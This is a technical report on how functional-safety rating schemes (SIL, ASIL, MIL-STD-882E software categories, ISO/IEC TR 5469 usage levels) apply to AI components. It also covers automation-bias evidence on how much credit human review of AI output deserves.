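
The carmaker sets a safety goal to prevent a hazard, and the goal takes on the hazard's ASIL. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the requirements derived from the goal inherit this ASIL. Engineers can sometimes lower a requirement's ASIL by splitting the requirement between independent parts. The same hazard can get different ASILs in different systems. Becker and colleagues rated unintended swerving ASIL B for the brakes because they assumed that the driver could still steer, but they note that it may rate higher if a steering fault causes it.

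A model in isolation has neither a hazard nor a safety function, so neither scheme can rate it. Suppose two cars use the same model to detect pedestrians, but one car sounds a warning and the other applies the brakes. If the model detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the first car beeps, while the second may brake hard on a motorway. Becker and colleagues rated unintended deceleration ASIL D.

Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, reach the same conclusion about SIL in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They treat the control system as a black box when setting its level, so whether it contains AI makes no difference. The level for speech recognition depends on what the system does with the words. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would surely need a SIL. An assistance system normally would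 not, provided that a person can always override it, but this condition is hard to meet if the person has to notice the error first.

### Whether software can have a failure rate

The SIL table consists of failure rates, but software fails systematically. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software's safety as if its failures were random. If that is right, nobody can use compliance with a standard to show that a program fails less than once in 10 million hours.

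The usual reply is that IEC 61508 does not require this of ordinary software. The failure rates apply to random hardware faults, and for software the SIL determines how developers must work. In the part of the list that Lundteigen reproduces, the standard highly recommends systematic checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 3 and 4 but not at SIL 1 and 2. Similarly, for handling errors, ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C, and both that and independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. So "SIL 3 software" describes how developers built and checked the software, which is good evidence of care but weak evidence of any particular failure rate.

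Learned models complicate this reply. Many of the prescribed methods assume that a person wrote the code to a full specification, but a model is trained only on examples. Developers can also measure a model's error rate, at least on test data. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose treating a model's errors as random failures and giving them part of the system's budget for dangerous failures.

This budget is very small. SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A component that makes one safety-relevant decision a minute makes 6 million in that time, so the model must make fewer than one dangerous error in 6 million decisions even if it uses the whole budget. Relying on a record of safe use is hardly easier. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single unit. A thousand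 units in constant use could reach the SIL 1 figure in four months, but would need 34 years for SIL 4.

They conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself, and demonstrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one number. Assuming the number follows a normal distribution, they calculate the probability of each kind of error. They call this an academic example, since developers would have to justify the assumption in practice. Salay and colleagues also warn that a measured error rate may not match the rate in use. They doubt that more training data could ever make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, and recommend redundant models or strict limits on what the component may do.

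The budget approach looks reasonable for a narrow classifier in stable conditions, such as a camera that inspects the same kind of part all day. For a language model that reads whatever people write, Khlaaf's objection seems stronger, and it is safer to not assign the model a SIL and to protect people by other means.

The experts also disagree about whether the current standard, from 2010, allows AI in safety functions. Lundteigen reads it as a ban. Braband and Schäbe point out that the relevant entry advises against AI for correcting faults at SIL 2 to 4, and argue that this does not cover AI built into the control system. The next edition should settle much of this. Its draft scope, posted by the British standards body BSI, divides AI software into technology classes. The standard would apply directly to class I, but to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting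 on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists publication as expected in early 2027.

### Risk matrices can rank risks wrongly

Companies often use a risk matrix, such as the Department of Defense's grid of severity and probability, to decide which hazards need protection. The ASIL table is a risk matrix with three factors. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these matrices can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

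Suppose the hospital calls a fault "likely" if its yearly probability is 1% or more, and "major" if it would harm 10 patients or more. A fault that is both likely and major is High, one that is either is Medium, and one that is neither is Low. The hospital finds two faults:

| Fault | Yearly probability | Patients harmed | Rating | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router outage | 0.9% | 100 | Medium | 0.90 patients |
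| Wrong dose table | 1.1% | 11 | High | 0.12 patients |

If the hospital could afford to fix only one, it would choose the dose table and leave a risk more than seven times as large. Giving extra weight to accidents that harm many people at once would widen the gap. The error arises because the grid puts 11 patients and 100 patients in the same band but 0.9% and 1.1% in different bands. Narrower bands make such errors smaller but don't remove them.

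The ASIL table has the same weakness. A driving situation that takes up 11% of a car's time on the road counts as E4, and so does one that takes up 90%. A hazard also takes its highest ASIL from any situation, so one that reaches D in a single situation gets the same rating as one that reaches D in a hundred. This is acceptable for carmakers because they use the ASIL to decide how carefully to engineer each safety goal, not which one to drop.

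Defenders of matrices can fairly say that when people lack good numbers, a rough grid is better than none for separating trivial hazards from deadly ones. This supports using a matrix for the first sorting and calculating wherever the figures exist, as in the tank example. An assessor who keeps the estimates behind each rating can also see when a hazard is close to a boundary.

### Harms outside both schemes

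ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both limit harm to physical injury and damage to people's health, so the Home Office's visa router would get no SIL or ASIL however badly it treated applicants. The lack of a rating does not mean its risk is low.

ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by a malfunction. Salay and colleagues recommend widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact, even when nothing has malfunctioned. They give the example of a driver who trusts an automated steering function so much that they stop watching the road.

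One response is to keep the method and extend the severity scale. Khlaaf illustrates this with a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as Critical because the discrimination could injure several people physically or mentally. The likelihood is rated Occasional, which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

This places discrimination in the grid, but the assessor still needs to know how much of it is tolerable. Lundteigen acknowledges that tolerable rates are hard to set even for fatal accidents, because any rate above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable. Engineers have nevertheless agreed on rates such as once in 10,000 years. It is much harder to say how often an immigration office may treat someone unfairly because of their nationality, and without that rate no one can derive a SIL.

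## Rate how much control the component has over the outcome

The US military standard and a technical report from ISO and IEC both have scales that directly grade a component's role inside a system. An assessor can use these scales without knowing how often the component fails. SIL and ASIL determine how much protection a system needs, but they don't grade the component's role.

### The five software control categories

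The Department of Defense sorts software by what it controls and by what else could prevent an accident. It took the definitions from a 2010 handbook on software safety, according to Smith's conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). This table condenses them from the text of *MIL-STD-882E*:

| Category | Software that controls equipment | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls it with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in before an accident | – |
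| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in | Displays information that an operator must act on at once; a wrong or late display lets the accident happen |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard | Supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard |
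| 4. Influential | – | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing that matters to safety | Neither supplies nor carries information that matters to safety or is urgent |

The right-hand column matters most for components that rank, route or calculate. Software that only displays a number can be in category 2, one step below full autonomy.

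The assessor then combines the category with the severity of the hazard to find the software criticality index:

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 4 requires only safety testing. Index 3 adds an analysis of requirements and architecture, index 2 adds the design, and index 1 adds the code. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have agreed that the software belongs at that index.

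For a hazard that could kill, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, so adding an independent mechanism doesn't reduce the developers' work until the protection is strong enough for category 3. Severity can outweigh control. Autonomous software that could at worst make someone miss a few days of work gets index 3, the same as influential software for a fatal hazard.

### Placing the ranker, the router and the calculator

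The Department wrote these categories for software that controls hardware, so an assessor has to interpret them broadly to apply them to the hospital. The placements below treat influence over which patients get attention as a form of control, and they all assume a hazard that could kill.

| Component | Arrangement | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Nobody is responsible for spotting urgent messages in the billing queue | 1 | 1 |
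| Router | A separate program scans the billing queue every few minutes and pages a nurse | 2 | 1 |
| Calculator | The clinician accepts the dose and nobody else checks it | 2 | 1 |
| Calculator | A pharmacist recalculates the dose from a second record of the weight, and separate software enforces a limit for the patient's age | 3 | 2 |
| Ranker | The queue takes nine hours and nobody checks the bottom | 2 | 1 |
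| Ranker | The queue takes nine hours, but a nurse checks the bottom every half hour and a separate program flags urgent symptoms | 3 | 2 |
| Ranker | Nurses clear the queue in ten minutes | 4 | 3 |

The router does not belong in category 5, even though it controls no equipment, because that category excludes software that transports safety-significant or urgent data, which is nearly all the router does. A billing clerk who happens to notice a message about chest pain does not move the router out of category 1, because the definition calls for "predetermined" detection and intervention. To meet that requirement, the hospital would have to plan the check and assign someone to do it.

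The ranker's index runs from 3 to 1 without any change to its code.

The 2010 handbook, quoted in an NDIA briefing, also requires analysts building a fault tree to assume that software fails every time unless someone has analysed it or given other grounds for trusting it. The hospital's tree gave the router a 1 in 100 chance of sending a message about chest pain to the wrong queue. With that chance set to 1, the first branch rises from 2 delayed patients per 1,000 to 200. Although 200 isn't a forecast, using it makes the hospital justify its safeguards as if the router were worthless until there is evidence that the router works.

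### Why "influential" is the hardest category to apply

Category 4 (Influential) attracts vendors because it describes software that informs decisions and it carries a low index. The category covers information "of a safety-related nature", but elsewhere the standard reserves "safety-related" for harm that is only Marginal or Negligible. On a strict reading, this excludes information about a fatal hazard from Category 4, yet the matrix assigns index 3 to Category 4 software with a fatal hazard.

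Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) take the strict view in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper for the US Navy. When a hazard is catastrophic, they rate software that supplies safety-critical information no safer than category 3, so its index cannot be better than 2. This seems the better reading for a component whose error could kill someone. The ranker with the ten-minute queue can stay in category 4 only if a ten-minute delay could not plausibly kill anyone. If it could, the ranker moves to category 3, or to category 2 if it lacks the independent protections.

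Assessors can also easily overlook the condition that the operator need not act to avoid an accident. They may check it by asking what happens when the output is missing, but a wrong output can be worse. If the ranker crashes, the nurses fall back on order of arrival, but if it puts an emergency at number 160, they never reach it. The ranker looks influential when assessors consider only missing output, but semi-autonomous once they consider wrong output, and the rating has to be based on the worse case.

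The category can change even if the software doesn't. Suppose that for the first few months clinicians work out each dose by hand and use the calculator to confirm it. They would question a suggestion that didn't match their own figure, so the calculator would only influence their decision. A year later, most of them have stopped calculating doses themselves, and a wrong suggestion goes into the prescription.

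To check a category 4 rating, the assessor can assume that the operator believes the wrong output, then name what would still prevent the accident. If the assessor can't name anything, the component does not belong in category 4.

### Adapting the categories to machine learning

Nagy and Sivapragasam tried the military method on a fictional programme in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. A neural network recognises the recipient, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. They found no gap in how analysts assign the severity, the category and the index, because none of these depends on whether the function uses AI.

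Index 1 requires analysis of the code, which normally includes checking that tests exercise every condition that can change a decision. A trained network has few such conditions in its code because its behaviour comes from learned numbers. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that developers probably could not complete the index 1 work for a machine learning function. The standard would then require the programme to record a High contribution to system risk.

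Their answer is to reduce the component's control. They would add three columns to the usual hazard worksheet. In these, developers:

1. record whether the function learns from simulations or from a sample of the cases it will meet
2. explain why ordinary code could not do the job
3. justify any autonomy by showing why neither a person nor conventional hardware or software could check the output.

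If no check can be added, the developers must describe the method's weaknesses, its expected success rate and the source of its training data.

The proposal's main merit is that it makes control a design decision that someone has to defend. It helps less with the analysis itself. For a fatal hazard, moving a function from category 2 to category 3 changes its index from 1 to 2, which removes the code analysis but not the design analysis. The paper lists as an open question what design analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

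The US Army's Aviation and Missile Command has gone further and begun to rewrite its own software safety regulation for AI. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, marks the criteria for control authority, the criteria for severity and the level of rigour among the parts that need adapting. The slides do not give the new criteria. They do recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

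- The controller does not take the action.
- It takes the action when it should not.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or carries on too long.

Going through this list for each output would catch the ranker's problem, since it separates a missing action from a wrong one.

A new edition of the military standard could settle some of this, but the Department has not committed to one. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group found 62 gaps in the current text. The group could recommend revising the standard, replacing parts of it, or cancelling it in favour of a civilian one. An edition F would follow only if the Department's standardisation council approved a revision. Mutuel lists AI and machine learning among the topics for edition F. A standards catalogue gives the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the most current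 version, but the Department issued that change to deal with harm to civilians, not to deal with AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is narrower than the military standard and addresses how an AI system relates to a safety function. It is a technical report, so its advice is not binding. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The examples in the right-hand column for A1, B1, B2 and D are invented.

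| Usage level | Relation to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI runs in the safety-related system, which can decide automatically through it | A model detects dangerous pressure and closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | AI runs in the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model provides diagnostics inside that system |
| B1 | Engineers use AI only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the shutdown controller |
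| B2 | Engineers use AI only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A language model writes code for a pressure display |
| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model changes how often the plant needs its safety system |
| D | AI is outside the safety function, and segregation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect | A model on a separate network forecasts next month's sales |

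The level alone does not determine how dangerous a component is. For instance, a diagnostic model at A2 may be vital to safety or add very little to it, and the technical report notes that its evaluation can change accordingly.

A second scale grades the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. Class III covers AI for which no known methods are enough. One component can contain parts from several classes. The software libraries underneath a neural network might be class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely to be class II or III.

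The two scales combine as follows:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus requirements suited to the usage level | No suitable methods known |
| D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

The technical report is weakest on class II, where it gives the same entry, an "appropriate set of requirements", for every level from A1 to C and leaves engineers to work out what is appropriate. An assessor who rates a component C instead of A1 therefore knows that its influence is less direct, but not which work to drop. The military matrix is cruder about technology but specifies which analyses each index requires.

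Level D makes a much bigger difference because it is the only level open to a class III model and the only one at which a model may keep learning after installation. Anyone who wants to use such a model near a hazardous process therefore has a strong reason to argue that it belongs at level D.

### A hydrogen-leak forecaster at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) makes that argument for a system that would help operators refuel ships. Hydrogen can burn once it reaches 4% of the air. If a sensor detects that much in the space around the ship's tank connection, an emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically. Shutdowns are costly, so the system is meant to warn operators early enough to avoid them.

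The system first uses seven small neural networks to estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. It then uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to forecast how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. If the forecast gas concentration approaches 4%, the system recommends measures such as slowing the refuelling or turning on ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them.

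The case for level D is that the shutdown system contains no AI. It has its own sensors, controller and valves, and would meet its required SIL alone. The forecaster receives copies of the sensor readings and cannot operate anything. Flehmig and colleagues argue that if the forecaster fails, operators may take unnecessary precautions, but the shutdown will still work.

This shows that the forecaster cannot stop the automatic shutdown from operating, provided that copying the sensor data is harmless, which the designers would have to prove. But level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function, and the example for level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If the forecaster worked as intended, it would lower the demand rate by avoiding shutdowns, so it would belong in level C.

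As with the tank's shutdown, the SIL that the ship's shutdown system needs depends on how often it is needed, even though the equipment works equally well whether that is once a year or once a decade. Suppose a leak large enough to trigger the shutdown starts once every six years, and operators who watch the raw readings stop half of these leaks in time. The shutdown is then needed once every 12 years. If the company tolerates an uncontrolled build-up once in 10,000 years, the shutdown must reduce the risk by a factor of 833, which is SIL 2. If reassuring forecasts led the operators to wait, and they stopped none of the leaks, the factor would double to 1,667, which is SIL 3.

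The forecasts could realistically be too reassuring. The researchers had data from 32 tests, 26 of them unique, and few involved large leaks. The networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system would understate the danger when a leak is at its worst. They rely on monitoring software to flag such cases, but they have not built it yet.

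The forecast errors are also large relative to the 4% limit. When the forecasts used the networks' own estimate of the leak, they were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Test concentrations went up to 28%, so the error near the limit may be smaller. The operator sees a 95% range, which contained 99% of the readings when the model was given the true leak rate. But the range was about 13 points wide on average, so it would often include both safe and flammable concentrations.

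The operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand. A low forecast could persuade them to hold off, so the AI could also affect the safety function without acting on its wiring.

Level C therefore fits better. The design could still be allowed, because level C explicitly includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. But the designers would have to show that the models are class I or II and meet any extra requirements, and they could not let the models learn during use. Flehmig and colleagues present the design as a starting point and the classification as their interpretation.

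### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the technical specification that will follow the report, could make the line between C and D clearer. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI that engineers use to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance on the same matters, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will give examples.

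ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of TS 22440 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft in 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the specification as a committee draft. The next edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for its rules on class II software, so engineers would have to wait for those rules if the specification came out later than the standard.

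### Where the scales agree and differ

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency grades AI by how people and machines share the work. Mutuel lists the six levels as human augmentation (1A), help with decisions (1B), cooperation (2A), collaboration (2B), automatic decisions that a person can override (3A) and automatic decisions that nobody can override (3B). The US Army slides use the same labels, and the Army command expects to receive systems at every level except 3B.

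All three scales separate AI that acts from AI that advises, and rate automatic action as the more demanding case. They differ in what else they count, as a few placements show. The placements are judgements, and the details of a real system could change them.

| Component | Military category | TR 5469 usage level | Aviation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that closes a tank's inlet valve in an emergency, with a mechanical relief valve as backup | 2 | A1 | 3A or 3B |
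| Model that runs the tank normally, with a separate shutdown | 2 | C | 3A |
| Hydrogen-leak forecaster | 3 or 4 | C | 1B |
| Hospital dose calculator with no other check | 2 | None | 1B |

The model that runs the tank fully controls the valves, but it gets only level C because the usage levels measure its effect on the shutdown function. Its errors can still start the emergency that the shutdown has to stop. A low usage level is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the AI could cause.

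The dose calculator has no usage level because the hospital has no electronic safety function for it to affect. It is rated 1B on the aviation scale, like the hydrogen forecaster, because both help a person decide. Only the military categories account for what happens if that person believes a wrong answer. An automatic shutdown backs up the forecaster, but no similar safeguard stops a wrong dose from reaching the patient.

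For a component that ranks, routes or calculates, the military categories are therefore the most useful of the three, even outside the armed forces. The usage levels are worth adding when the plant has a safety function that the AI might disturb. The hydrogen forecaster also shows that the problem with "influential" arises in more than one standard. Its military category depends on whether information about an explosion can be merely influential when there is a shutdown as backup, and its usage level depends on whether changing an operator's behaviour counts as an effect. In both cases the higher rating is the cautious choice, unless the designers can show that the protection would still work if the operator trusted a wrong forecast.

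## Decide how much human review may lower the rating

Vendors often argue that because a person checks a component's output, the component only advises and deserves a lower tier. On the military scale, this argument would move the hospital's dose calculator from index 1 to index 3, which requires much less analysis. Carmakers make a similar allowance when they rate whether a driver could avoid a crash. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but also names the tendency to over-trust them (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

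The argument works only if the person catches the errors, which an organisation can measure. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should rely on human overseers only where they have proved that the overseers prevent harm in that case.

### The errors that remain after review

The argument amounts to a short formula:

remaining errors = component's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

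Suppose the calculator gets 20 doses in every 1,000 wrong. If clinicians miss 10% of the wrong doses, 2 reach patients, and if they miss 80%, 16 do.

A single miss rate can mislead, because a dose 100 times too high is much easier to spot than a doubled one. The assessor should therefore apply the formula to each kind of error and add the results. The table shows this calculation with invented figures per 1,000 doses.

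| | Obvious errors | Share missed | Plausible errors | Share missed | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15 | 2% | 5 | 60% | 3.3 |
| New model, equally careful reviewers | 1 | 2% | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| New model, reviewers who now trust it more | 1 | 2% | 5 | 80% | 4.0 |

The new model makes 70% fewer errors, but patients hardly benefit, because clinicians were already catching the errors it no longer makes. If clinicians then review less carefully, more wrong doses reach patients than before. The hospital also can't reuse the old catch rate of about 84%, because equally careful clinicians would catch only half of the new model's errors.

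Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which adds a second term:

remaining errors = e × m + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the component's error rate, m is the share of its errors that reviewers miss, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. If clinicians wrongly change 1% of the new model's correct doses, they add about 10 errors per 1,000 and remove only 3, so the hospital would have fewer wrong doses without the review.

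### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The best-known medical experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

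When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The product was simulated and had a high error rate, so the figures may not carry over to a real clinic.

Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

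Doctors who received error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed advice. Both groups received sound advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the second group's accuracy on the three cases with flawed advice was about 62%. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Participants had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, so haste does not obviously explain the errors.

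Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how much they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly defective and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

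Recruitment adds a difficulty, because each recommendation can be reasonable on its own even when the overall pattern is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally well qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. For high-status jobs, participants who saw no AI advice favoured White applicants 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI advice recommended only the White applicants, and fell to 9% when it recommended only applicants from the other group. When the advice had a milder bias, modelled on real language models, it favoured White applicants about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

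The participants were online volunteers with four minutes per shortlist, but those with hiring experience were no more resistant to the biased advice. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. None of them could have spotted the bias in one shortlist, since any three of the four qualified applicants were a defensible choice, and it shows only when someone counts the choices over many shortlists.

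In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or loan in 12 pairs. Some chose alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

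Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the outcome. People who chose alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. Most participants would also have earned more by following either AI than they did by making their own choices.

An assessor needs to know how many of the wrong outputs people corrected. An override rate measures only how often people disagreed with the system, so a vendor could present those frequent overrides as proof of vigilant oversight even if people missed many of the errors. In this experiment, people rejected a good deal of useful advice and still absorbed the bias.

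### Where reviewers did better

The evidence is mixed. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist made an assessment alone and another made one with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted ones and 13.1% of the assisted ones.

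The cardiologists had the original scans and heart traces as well as the written reports, so they could check AMIE's claims. They could also question it in a chat window. In one case AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that didn't exist, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist asked about it. Cardiologists reported a false statement of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases.

This is good evidence that doctors with AMIE did better than doctors without it. It does not give a catch rate, because the 6.5% leaves out any false statements the cardiologist missed. The hospital might sensibly adopt such a tool and still give no credit for review when rating it. Without that credit, a component can still be used, but its developers have to do the work of the stricter tier.

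Experience protected readers from the AI's false positives in one small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the correct "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times. Perhaps they did better than Dratsch's experts because the AI pointed to a particular blood vessel, which a specialist can look at and dismiss, while an overall category for a mammogram gives the reader nothing as specific to check.

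Doctors in routine practice may also copy less than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from doctors with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes could look alike whether or not doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes, so the result is of little use for estimating the catch rate.

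Reviewers seem to do best when they can check a claim quickly against something the AI didn't produce. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### When review deserves credit

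Process plants have long relied on people as safeguards, but their safety specialists credit them with much less risk reduction than AI vendors tend to assume. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action 1 time in 10. A rate of 1 in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* notes that some companies give no credit at all, partly because human error rates are hard to measure.

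INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, has a more detailed method called Omega 20. A human check gets no credit unless it is independent of whatever caused the problem, can prevent the accident, and is much faster than the accident. The assessor then starts from a failure rate of 1 in 100 and raises it for anything that makes the problem harder to detect, diagnose or act on. A check that fails at least 1 time in 10 gets no credit, a better one counts as reducing the risk by a factor of 10, and no human check can count for more than a factor of 100.

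Review by the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would not lower the rating on this scale, given how they performed when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors halves the harm, but lowering the rating by one SIL step requires a tenfold reduction. Even the figure of 1 in 10 may be too optimistic for a reviewer of AI output. The operator HSE describes usually responds to an alarm, whereas a clinician who reads a wrong dose has to notice the error unprompted.

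For an AI component, the hospital should give credit only if it can show five things.

The reviewer needs enough **time** to do the check and act on it before harm occurs. A clinician who approves 40 prescriptions an hour has 90 seconds for each, including opening the record. A pharmacist who checks doses every evening is too late to correct a dose that the patient takes at noon.

The reviewer also needs **independent information**. A clinician who repeats the calculation with the same incorrect patient weight will approve the wrong dose. INERIS does not count people's ability to notice their own slips as an independent check, so the clinician who entered the weight doesn't qualify, but a second person or a check at a separate stage of the work does.

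**Authority to overrule** has to exist in practice as well as on paper. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes noticing a problem from having the opportunity, ability and resources to intervene. At the Home Office's Croydon office, decisions that went against the streaming tool's colour received extra review, which gave officers a reason to agree with the tool. The professionals in Gaudeul's follow-up interviews were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

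The **workload** must be light enough for reviewers to pay attention. Guidance that HSE cites for safety-related alarms requires the plant to state the operator's expected workload and performance and to verify both. For the hospital, workload means the number of outputs each clinician reviews on the busiest shift, including the correct ones. INERIS insists that assessors study how people actually do the work, because written procedures leave out the shortcuts people take.

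Finally, the hospital needs a **measured catch rate** for the errors that matter. The other four conditions make it plausible that reviewers catch errors, but don't guarantee it. The doctors in Pakistan had time, other reference material and freedom to ignore ChatGPT, and its wrong advice still misled them.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A tester who plants errors can measure what share of them reviewers catch. Real errors don't allow this, because nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. Airports have used planted errors for years. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags for screeners to spot, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Screeners who find less than a target percentage in a month receive further training.

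A test of the dose calculator could adapt the steps in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science:

1. Two pharmacists independently work out the correct doses for a set of fictional patients.
2. A tester changes one thing in each case, such as the unit of weight, so that the wrong dose has a known cause.
3. The calculator shows the wrong doses to clinicians during ordinary work, and the software blocks any that they approve.
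4. The tester records who caught each error, how long it took and what information they had.
5. The tester repeats the exercise with clinicians who know that they are looking for errors.

Only the result from ordinary work counts towards credit, but comparing the two results helps to explain it. If clinicians catch 90% of errors when they are looking for them and 40% otherwise, they can recognise the errors but normally don't look hard enough, so a lighter workload might help. If they catch 40% both times, they probably lack the information or skill to recognise the rest.

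The planted errors have to resemble the errors the calculator makes. A test full of absurd doses would measure the 2% miss rate in the earlier table, not the 60% miss rate for plausible errors. The tester should use real errors from past records where possible, and report results for obvious and plausible errors separately.

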